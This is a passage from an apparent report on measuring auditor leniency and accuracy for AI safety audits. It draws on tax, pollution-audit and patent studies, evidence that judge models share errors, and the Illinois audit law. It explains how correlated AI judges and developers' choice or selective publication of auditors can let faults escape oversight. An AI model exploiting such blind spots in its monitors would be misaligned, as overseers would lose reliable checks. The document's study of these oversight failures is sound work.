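The last equation multiplies the auditors' rates because the method assumes that their errors are independent given the truth. Once we know whether a case is faulty, knowing A's verdict must not help us predict B's. The method also assumes that each auditor is equally accurate in both groups.

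Suppose the auditors from the first example examine 1,000 cases in each group. Their reports would typically look like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report | 74 | 27 |
| Only A reports | 126 | 59 |
| Only B reports | 126 | 116 |
| Neither reports | 674 | 798 |

In group 1, each auditor reports 20% of the cases. If their reports were unrelated, they would both report about 40 cases, but the table shows 74. The excess of 34 arises because both auditors respond to real faults. In group 2, the excess is about 15. As a share of all cases, the excess in either group is:

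excess = π(1 − π)(*H*ₐ − *F*ₐ)(*H*ᵦ − *F*ᵦ)

Between the groups, A's report rate falls by 11.4 points and B's by 5.7. Each fall equals the difference between the groups' fault rates multiplied by that auditor's *H* − *F*. Dividing the excess by the product of the two falls therefore cancels the auditors' accuracy and leaves only the fault rates:

π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₁ − π₂)² = 0.034/(0.114 × 0.057) ≈ 5.2

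π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₁ − π₂)² = 0.0147/(0.114 × 0.057) ≈ 2.3

Fault rates of 30% and 10% solve these equations, apart from rounding. A's *H* − *F* is then 11.4/20, or 0.57, which gives A a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The same steps give B a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. The calculation doesn't require knowing whether any particular case was faulty.

Fault rates of 70% and 90% solve the equations equally well, but they imply that both auditors are more likely to report a sound case than a faulty one. Analysts rule out this solution by assuming that the auditors do better than guessing. If the two groups have the same fault rate, the second group adds no information and the method fails.

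The equal-accuracy assumption is doubtful when the groups are versions of one system. Developers tend to fix obvious faults first, so the faults that remain in the new version may be harder to find. Data from two auditors and two groups can't reveal this problem, because a model with six unknowns can usually fit six numbers whether or not its assumptions hold. A third auditor would give 14 numbers and eight unknowns, leaving six numbers for checking the model.

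### Tax examiners who find about half

The economist Jonathan Feinstein took a different approach to inspections in which some violations go unnoticed. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, set out a family of models that estimate violations and detection together. In the simplest version:

chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance that the inspector detects it

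Suppose inspectors C and D visit similar firms, and C records violations at 30% of them and D at 15%. D then detects violations half as often as C. But C's figure could mean that 30% of firms break the rules and C catches all of them, or that 60% do and C catches half. As with the reference auditor in the two-way model, the records show how the inspectors compare but not how many violations both miss. To estimate that, analysts need further assumptions, such as which factors affect violations, which affect detection and how the unexplained variation is distributed.

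Feinstein had already applied such a model in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), which examines how nuclear inspectors differ in detecting violations and how undetected violations relate to abnormal events at the plants. The most detailed results concern tax. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) applies two equations to American audits from 1982 and 1985. The first uses characteristics such as income and type of business to predict how much income a taxpayer hides. The second predicts what fraction of the hidden income the examiner finds, from none to all. In each year, 43 examiners had at least 15 cases, and the second equation includes a separate effect for each of them.

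The average examiner found about 50% of the hidden income in both years. How much evasion an audit recorded depended at least as much on the examiner as on the taxpayer. For 1985, Feinstein estimated that true evasion was 1.96 times the detected amount (90% interval ±0.49). The absolute detection rates are less certain than the differences between examiners, and Feinstein warns that it isn't always possible to identify both equations.

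The IRS, the American tax authority, has used this approach in its estimates of unpaid tax for 2001 and later years. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the adjustment raised one estimate of the annual tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO also notes that the IRS had not analysed why examiners missed so much.

Feinstein's tax model assumes that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. The Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* notes that appeals sometimes reverse examiners' findings, and that the method may magnify these errors. If an examiner records $100 of hidden income and an appeal removes $20, multiplying the original figure by 1.96 turns the $20 mistake into about $39. The assumption would be harder to defend for AI audits. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, wrongly raised a blocker on 16% of the functions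 that passed Dong's hidden tests.

### Faults that every auditor misses

A panel's scores can't be used to detect a fault that every auditor misses. Missing the fault raises all the auditors' scores for that system, and the two-way model counts the increase as better quality. If a developer removes the faults auditors can see and leaves the ones they can't, the model will also overstate how close the system is to being free of faults.

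Hui and Walter's method also misses faults that neither auditor can detect. Suppose group 1 contains another 100 faulty cases, and group 2 another 50, that neither auditor can distinguish from sound ones. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the method still gives fault rates of 30% and 10%. The true rates are 40% and 15%, and A's hit rate in group 1 is about 46%, not 60%.

Dong could count such faults because the hidden tests independently showed which functions were faulty. Three auditor models raised no blocker for 57 of the 110 faulty functions in any of 20 readings. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the written specification didn't settle the behaviour that the hidden tests required, so many of the misses may reflect unclear requirements more than weak auditors. After three more auditor models brought the total to 40 readings, there were still 32 functions that no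 model had reported.

Extra auditors help less when their misses are related. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a model from reliability engineering to auditors that share components such as an underlying language model. A shared weakness makes all of them miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. With *k* auditors, the chance that all of them miss it is:

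γ + (1 − γ)*q*ᵏ

If γ is 20% and *q* is 25%, one auditor misses 40% of faults, two together miss 25%, and four miss 20.3%. Adding more auditors of the same kind can't bring the figure below 20%. If the misses were independent, four auditors who each missed 40% would together miss only 2.6%. These values are illustrative, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples also use assumed probabilities, not measured ones.

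Using different components doesn't guarantee independence either, because some faults are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which people independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

### Nine judges, about two independent votes

The best measurement of shared errors among judge models comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people, and treated the most common human label as correct. The main result uses a formula from survey statistics that converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

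effective votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. Two other sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a task in which judges chose the better of two answers gave 1.99.

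All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. They all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

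Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation and cut the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Kohli also tested the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without known answers. Like Hui and Walter's method, it assumes that judges' errors are independent. On the first set of sentences it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. When judges share mistakes, the method can count their agreement as accuracy and give those judges more weight.

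The figure of two votes doesn't apply directly to safety audits. The judges classified short texts and didn't have to elicit any behaviour, and several were old models by 2026. Kohli also deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But this can't fully explain the low figure, because the judges provided only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

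A different kind of check can find faults that a panel of similar judges misses. In Dong's study of scientific results, a program that traced every number to its source caught all 49 reports with inconsistent figures. It caught none of the 25 reports in which the same false figure appeared everywhere, but the auditor model flagged 23 of those, often after working out the answer itself. Of the 140 faulty data tables, a rule-based program caught 92, the auditor model caught 65, and the two together caught 112.

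How organisers combine the checks also matters. In *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, the blogger elmerdata describes an August 2026 study by Yang Shu that added an outside signal, such as test results, to a panel of judges. The signal improved accuracy by 10.4 to 23.3 points when the judges were split, but did not improve it otherwise. If a failed test counts as one more vote, nine judges who share a mistake will outvote it.

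## Does it matter who chooses the auditor?

A developer that hires its own auditor has reason to prefer one who gives good results. The two-way model can still correct for auditors' usual leniency if the panel is connected and additive, but it can't correct for choices that depend on how well an auditor suits a particular system or on whether the last result was lucky.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

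Suppose auditor A is 10 points more lenient than auditor B, and developers know it. The developer of a weak system, W, hires A, who gives it 60. The developer of a strong system, S, hires B, who gives it 70, so S leads by 10 points in the published scores. If both auditors have also assessed a third system, and A scored it 10 points higher than B did, a reader can put S at 80 on A's scale, 20 points ahead of W.

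Sorting like this is common in studies of pay. *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality* (Card, Heining and Kline, 2013) covers 1985 to 2009, when high-wage workers became increasingly concentrated in high-wage workplaces. The additive model still described wages well.

### Dropping an auditor after an unlucky result

Suppose A and B are equally lenient, and a system has a true quality of 70. A draws hard test cases by chance and gives it 62. The developer switches to B, who gives it 70. Subtracting one score from the other makes B look 8 points more lenient than A, although the whole difference comes from the test cases A drew.

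Random errors in audit scores average out over many systems if they don't affect who switches auditors. But suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers leave A for B whenever the error lowers their score. About half will switch, and A's scores for their systems will be 4 points too low on average (0.8 × 5), so B will appear 4 points more lenient than it is. The errors raised the scores of the developers who stayed with A, but B never assesses their systems, so their results can't offset the bias. A larger panel would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

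The error also affects systems whose developers never switched. If B correctly gives another system 75, the adjustment lowers the score to 71.

The simplest protection is for A to assess the same version again after the developer has decided to leave, since luck in the new result can't have influenced that decision. Analysts should then compare B's score with A's new result alone, because averaging the new result with the 62 would keep half of the error in the 62.

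### Choosing an auditor who suits the system

A developer may also look for an auditor who is unusually generous to its own system. Suppose auditors A and B are equally lenient on average, and systems X and Y both have a true quality of 70. A scores X 5 points too high and Y 5 points too low, while B does the reverse. Each developer starts with the auditor who underrates its system, then switches to the one who overrates it.

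| Switch | Old auditor's score | New auditor's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X moves from B to A | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| Y moves from A to B | 65 | 75 | +10 |

If the panel includes only X's switch, A appears 10 points more lenient than B, and the adjustment lowers the scores of other systems that A has assessed. If it includes both switches, the two changes cancel and the estimated leniency gap is zero, which is correct. But X and Y both publish scores of 75, and correcting for the auditors' usual leniency doesn't remove the extra 5 points.

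### Publishing only the good results

A developer that doesn't switch auditors can still choose which results to publish. Suppose B scores systems 10 points lower than A on average, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 5, and developers publish only scores of 65 or more. The table shows what happens when both auditors assess many systems whose expected score from A is 70.

| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
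|---|---|---|
| Average of all results | 70 | 60 |
| Share of results published | 84% | 16% |
| Average of published results | 71.4 | 67.6 |

In the published scores, B is only 3.8 points below A. A more severe auditor's results need more luck to be published, so the published scores understate how much the auditors differ in severity.

A developer can also commission several audits and publish only the best score. With three equally lenient auditors and the same noise, that score is about 4 points too high on average. The developer keeps the other two scores private, so readers can't use them to see this bias or to link the three auditors in the panel.

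*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists hiding findings behind non-disclosure agreements among the known failures of audits in other fields. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment under such a contract happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

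### Checking for harmful selection

Analysts can look for these problems in the results, for example by checking whether scores fell suddenly just before a switch. If A gives the same version 70, 71 and 62, and the developer then switches auditors, the developer may well have reacted to bad luck. If A's scores were low from the start, a poor match or a severe auditor is more likely. The check requires repeated audits of an unchanged version, since otherwise the scores may have fallen because the system got worse.

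A second check compares switches in opposite directions. In a study of pay, a worker who moves to a firm with a higher premium should gain about as much as a worker who makes the reverse move loses. If workers moved mainly to firms that suited them personally, they would tend to gain from moves in both directions. In the German data, Card and colleagues found that the part of pay specific to the match between a worker and a workplace was small and stable over time.

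For audits, suppose A is 10 points more lenient than B. Without harmful selection, a system should lose 10 points when it moves from A to B and gain 10 when it moves from B to A. If every switch follows bad luck averaging 4 points, the changes become:

A to B: −10 + 4 = −6

B to A: 10 + 4 = 14

The two changes no longer add up to zero. Half the difference between them is still 10, the true leniency gap, if the bad luck is equally large in both directions. Both changes would also be more positive if systems generally improved between audits, so this check, too, works best on unchanged versions.

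Analysts can also compare system traits known before each audit, such as size, purpose and earlier incidents. Large differences between the systems that A and B receive suggest that developers didn't choose auditors at random. These differences matter most when the auditors share no systems and the comparison relies on each auditor receiving a similar mix. Systems with similar known traits may still differ in other ways.

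### What leniency designs contribute

Random assignment takes the choice away from the developer. The studies of patent examiners and other decision-makers that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues review depend on it, though their aim is to measure the effect of a decision, not to correct scores for leniency. Suppose one examiner grants 70% of applications and another grants 50%, and the patent office assigns applications by coin flip. Firms that drew the first examiner later file 2.4 more applications on average, and those that drew the second file 2.0. If the examiner affects later filings only by granting or refusing the patent, each grant leads to:

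(2.4 − 2.0)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 2 further applications

The examiners' leniency is useful here because it affects whether a firm gets a patent but is unrelated to the firm itself. A regulator could use the same design to learn how passing an audit affects a system's later safety record or sales. The design would fail if auditors also gave developers useful advice, because the choice of auditor would then affect those outcomes through the advice as well as the verdict.

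The American patent office sends each application to a group of specialists in that technology, and assignment is effectively random only within the group. Analysts therefore compare an examiner with colleagues who could have received the same application at about the same time. Audit organisers could similarly choose auditors at random from those qualified to test a particular kind of system.

The second is the leave-out estimate. When auditors share no systems, an analyst might measure an auditor's leniency by how far their average score is above everyone else's. Suppose an auditor receives five systems at random and one of them is 10 points better than the rest. That system raises the auditor's average by 2 points, so the auditor looks 2 points more lenient, and the adjustment wrongly subtracts those 2 points from the good system's score. The leave-out estimate avoids this by measuring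 leniency from the other four systems only, but it is noisier.

The same problem affects studies of patents, because a strong application makes its own examiner look lenient. Counting that application when measuring the examiner's leniency brings back part of the bias that random assignment was meant to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb based on the F statistic, which measures how well the examiner's identity predicts the decision. If F is about 10, roughly a tenth of the original bias remains. F can be low when there are many examiners, even if they differ a lot in leniency.

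### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

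The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

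The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual scheme, and the other 233 received a package with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
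- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

In the last season, the colleges also back-checked plants in the usual scheme, so the researchers could compare the results from both groups of auditors with an independent measurement.

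| Measure, last season | Usual scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported within the legal limit, compared with back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average audit reading minus back-check, in standard deviations (SD) | −0.30 | −0.09 |

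Under the usual scheme, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, which suggests that auditors were choosing figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The back-checks revealed how widespread the problem was because the people who made them had no client to please. Panel data from the usual auditors' reports couldn't have shown this, because they can't reveal leniency that all the auditors share.

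### The same auditor under two contracts

The selection of more honest audit firms doesn't explain the change. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both schemes at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. When they compared each firm with itself, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the new scheme. Without this within-firm comparison, the difference was 15 points.

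This is a problem for any panel that gives each auditor a single leniency, because the same firm was lenient when the plant hired and paid it and much less lenient under the new scheme. An auditor should count as a new auditor when its terms of engagement change, as a judge model does after an update. Suppose a developer hires an auditor directly for version 1, and a regulator assigns and pays the same auditor for version 2. If the score falls, the change in terms could account for the entire drop.

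### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. This comparison excludes plants that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 SD lower under the new scheme (standard error 0.10). Most of the reduction was in water pollutants, with no clear change in air pollution.

The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 SD. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

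The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limit, probably because only they faced a serious risk of harsh penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

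Some plants also filed no audit report, despite the risk of penalties. They made up between 26% and 36% of each group in each year. Among the plants that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller than among all plants and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues infer from this that especially dirty plants in the usual scheme tended not to file. A study that relied only on filed reports would have made the plants in the usual scheme look cleaner than they were and underestimated the benefit of the reform.

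### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, because every plant in the new scheme received the whole package. The bonus for accuracy, however, began only in the second year, and reported pollution in the new scheme then jumped by 0.26 SD relative to the usual scheme. The bonus is a likely cause, but all the auditors in the new scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

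Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts would have been weaker alone. If a plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor known for leniency still wins work, even when someone checks a fifth of the readings. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement, auditors have a reason to skip it. If the fee is higher but nobody checks the readings, auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

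More inspections were not an obvious substitute. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report on the same project, gives preliminary results from a separate experiment that roughly doubled government inspections from two to four a year. Plants inspected more often received more citations, but their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance.

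The reform cost about $1,300 extra per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 but warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the back-checks might start to collude with the auditors.

AI auditors have a harder job than the engineers in Gujarat because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how safe an AI system is. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but back-checks of AI audits would have to rely on a second auditor's judgment, faults that organisers planted, or later incidents.

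### Who chooses AI auditors now?

Illinois has gone furthest among American states, enacting the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent third party for an annual audit from January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers. The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act.

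| | Gujarat's usual scheme | Gujarat's new scheme | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How is the fee set? | By the market | Flat, then linked to accuracy | It may not depend on the results |

Under the act, the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses the next year's auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even when this year's fee is fixed.

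The act also restricts selective publication. The developer must post a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. Summaries may show whether each developer broadly complied, but a panel needs separate results for each criterion, and those may appear only in the full reports.

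Even the full reports might not reveal much about leniency. Each developer needs only one auditor a year, so the law doesn't create shared assessments. Auditors also judge whether a developer has substantially complied with its legal duties, so two developers could both comply even if one had much safer systems.

Laws in California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this a commitment that developers define for themselves, not a duty to have an audit. In July 2026 DLA Piper described the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. Congress is also discussing independent audits, and two legislators, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act".

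Published evaluations rarely explain how the auditor was chosen. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading AI models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it described the selection and payment of the auditors. Seventeen reports scored 0 and three scored 1. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a developer hired the first auditor it approached or the fifth.

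### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have good reasons to want a say in who audits them. An audit of a leading AI company may require expertise in model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and a team drawn at random from everyone who calls themselves an auditor could miss most of the faults. Such a team would look lenient, and its report might reassure people who ought to be worried. The Illinois act requires auditors to have demonstrated technical expertise.

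But an auditor can have the right expertise without being chosen by the developer. In Gujarat, the researchers drew only from certified auditors who had volunteered. More volunteered than the scheme needed, probably because it paid well. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, and consortia for audits that require more skills than any single organisation has. Organisers could pick at random from the accredited teams.

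The need for access is a stronger argument for letting developers choose their auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. (Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which could benefit from a larger market for audits.) A developer may show more to a team it trusts, and that team may then find faults that a team with less access would miss. In a panel, an auditor can therefore appear severe because they saw more. Comparing auditors fairly would require giving them the same access, or at least recording the differences.

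Auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues accept that yearly random assignment may be wasteful in such settings, and suggest assigning an auditor for several years. The auditor would then know the system better and still wouldn't depend on the developer for the next contract. But auditors may become less attentive over repeated visits, as restaurant inspectors seem to in the inspections described earlier.

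Security is the hardest objection to dismiss. An auditor with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could leak them or become a target for thieves, so a developer may reasonably refuse a team with poor safeguards. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow the developer's security protocols. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, under strict non-disclosure agreements. A developer could still use security as an excuse to reject a severe auditor. The body that assigns auditors could require and keep written reasons for each refusal, so that analysts could check whether developers tended to reject severe auditors.

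Some people argue that auditors will protect their reputations without such rules, especially in a market with a few large firms. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentration can help but doubt that it is enough. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

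There are too few leading AI systems for random assignment to replace overlap as a way of measuring leniency. But even with one developer, a random draw that the company can't overrule stops it from dropping an auditor after an unlucky result.

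## How much overlap between auditors is enough?

Each version that auditors share needs at least one extra audit, which costs money. One shared version is enough to compare two auditors, but the gap between their scores on it may be mostly noise. How much overlap a programme needs depends on how small a gap matters, and on whether the noise varies from case to case or affects a whole audit.

### More cases or more audits?

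If two auditors score separate random samples of *n* cases from the same version, the standard error of the gap between their averages is:

√(2σ²/*n*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for individual cases, which was 0.89 on the index in the study of Zara, the AI interviewer. Suppose organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 on that index, at the usual 5% significance level. The gap then has to be 2.8 times its standard error, which takes about 310 cases per auditor:

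*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 0.89²/0.2² ≈ 310

Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many cases, about 1,240 per auditor. But 20 cases per auditor would be enough to detect a gap of 0.79, the difference between Zara's two main reviewers.

This calculation covers only the noise that differs from case to case. A badly configured tool or a reviewer's unusually strict week affects every case in an audit. If this common noise has a variance of τ² in each audit, the standard error becomes:

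√(2τ² + 2σ²/*n*)

More cases shrink only the second term. The gap between Zara's reviewers varied across batches by more than sampling noise would explain, and the figures that Zhang and Esposito published imply that this extra variation had a standard deviation of about 0.1. That makes 2τ² about 0.01, with these consequences for detecting a gap of 0.2:

| Shared audits | Cases per auditor in each audit | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting it |
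|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.123 | 37% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.115 | 41% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.072 | 79% |

Even with unlimited cases, a single shared audit would detect the gap only about half the time. The five audits have to take place on separate occasions, each with a fresh set-up, because running the same faulty tool five times repeats the same error. If the gap is drifting steadily, the average of the five audits describes the auditors' past standards better than their present ones.

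Noise shared by a whole batch can also make a change in the system look more certain than it is. Zara's index rose by 0.20 around the April update. Chance would rarely produce such a rise if the recordings are treated as independent (p = 0.008), but it easily could if the four batches are the units of comparison (p = 0.29).

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that standard errors do not need to account for grouping among cases when each case is independently assigned to an examiner at random. Randomly splitting a batch between auditors similarly justifies the case-level standard error, but only for the gap between the auditors on that batch. An estimate of their usual gap must also account for noise shared by the cases within each audit.

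The best number of cases per audit depends on costs. If setting up a shared audit costs as much as scoring *k* cases, a fixed budget gives the most precise gap when:

*n* = √(*k*σ²/τ²)

With the figures above, σ²/τ² is about 158. The best number of cases per audit is then about 90 if setting up an audit takes as many resources as 50 cases, and about 280 if it takes as many as 500.

### Marking the same cases

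Auditors can save effort by marking the same cases, so that the cases' difficulty cancels. If the two auditors' scores for a case have a correlation of *r*, the case-level part of the gap's variance falls from 2σ²/*n* to:

2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*

The 310 cases per auditor fall to 155 if *r* is 0.5 and to 62 if *r* is 0.8. Zara's reviewers watched different recordings, so we can't estimate *r* from that study.

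However, overlap reduces the number of different cases the programme covers. Two auditors with time for 100 marks each can cover 200 different cases or both mark the same 100. If *r* is 0.5, marking the same cases halves the variance of the leniency gap but raises the variance of the system's average score by 50%. A sensible compromise is to have both auditors mark a sample of the cases and split the rest between them. If both of Zara's reviewers marked the same 60 recordings in each batch, they would need about five batches to detect a gap of 0.2, again assuming *r* is 0.5 and the gap varies between batches as it did in the study.

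Auditors can mark the same cases only when they work from the same records. If each auditor writes its own prompts and runs its own tests, the auditors can evaluate the same system but not the same answers, so some of the noise from the choice of tests remains.

### Four auditors and six systems

The assignment of auditors to systems matters, as does the number of audits. The following comparison assumes that the noise is independent across audits and has the same variance, *v*, in each. Jochmans and Weidner show that the precision of every estimate then depends only on *v* and on who assessed what. Organisers can therefore compare designs before running any audits.

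With four auditors and six systems, a connected panel needs at least 6 + 4 − 1 = 9 audits. These could form a chain, in which A and B share one system, B and C share another, and C and D share a third. Three auditors, including A and D, then each assess one of the remaining systems alone. The nine audits could also form a hub, in which all four auditors assess one system and a single auditor assesses each of the other five.

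Three more audits allow every pair of auditors to share a system:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Auditor B | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Auditor C | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Auditor D | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

In this design, A and B can be compared directly through system 1, with a variance of 2*v*. Their gaps from C give an indirect comparison with a variance of 4*v*, and their gaps from D give another. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the precisions of the three comparisons add up:

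1/(2*v*) + 1/(4*v*) + 1/(4*v*) = 1/*v*

The combined variance is therefore *v*, the same as the noise variance of a single audit. If all four auditors assess all six systems, A and B can be compared directly on all six, and averaging those comparisons gives a variance of 2*v*/6, or *v*/3.

| Design | Audits | Results to spare | Variance of the gap between two auditors | Variance of the gap between two systems |
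|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 0 | 2*v* to 6*v* | 2*v* to 8*v* |
| Hub | 9 | 0 | 2*v* | 2*v* to 4*v* |
| Every pair shares one system | 12 | 3 | *v* | 1.25*v* to 1.5*v* |
| Everyone assesses everything | 24 | 15 | *v*/3 | 0.5*v* |

If the noise in each audit has a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimated gap between the auditors at the ends of the chain has a standard error of 7.3 points. The standard error falls to 4.2 points with the hub, 3 with the twelve-audit design and 1.7 with the full design.

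The hub is more precise than the chain for the same number of audits, but it relies on one system. If A is unusually generous to that system, every comparison between A and another auditor is wrong, and the design has no extra audits that could reveal the error. Both nine-audit designs also split into separate groups if one of the linking audits fails, while the twelve-audit design stays connected if any one audit fails.

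The twelve-audit design has three spare results, which allow only a weak test of additivity. If additivity holds, the direct leniency gap between A and B should match the average of the two indirect estimates. But with 3 points of noise per audit, the difference between the direct gap and that average has a standard error of 6 points, so a discrepancy would have to be about 17 points for an analyst to have an 80% chance of noticing it. Repeating all twelve audits would halve the variance of each leniency gap and help separate interactions from noise. The full design also takes 24 audits, but it gives more precise gaps and covers every combination of auditor and system once.

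### Limited-mobility bias

When there is little overlap, errors in the estimates of leniency and quality tend to have opposite signs. If auditor A happens to draw cases that raise its score for a shared system by 4 points, A looks 4 points too lenient. The adjustment then wrongly subtracts 4 points from every system that only A assessed.

These errors distort any description of the panel as a whole. For example, every auditor in a large panel might assess one system common to all of them and one that no other auditor assesses. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for leniency, 5 for the quality of the systems with a single auditor, and 3 for the noise in each audit, and that leniency and quality are unrelated. The table shows what an analyst would find on average if the auditors share one system and if they share four.

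| | Truth | Estimate with one common system | Estimate with four common systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of leniency | 9 | 18 | 11.25 |
| Variance of quality | 25 | 43 | 36.25 |
| Covariance | 0 | −9 | −2.25 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.32 | −0.11 |

When the auditors have only one system in common, they appear to differ much more than they do. The negative correlation also makes it look as if developers of weak systems seek out lenient auditors, although none did. Adding more auditors with the same small overlap would make this false pattern look more certain.

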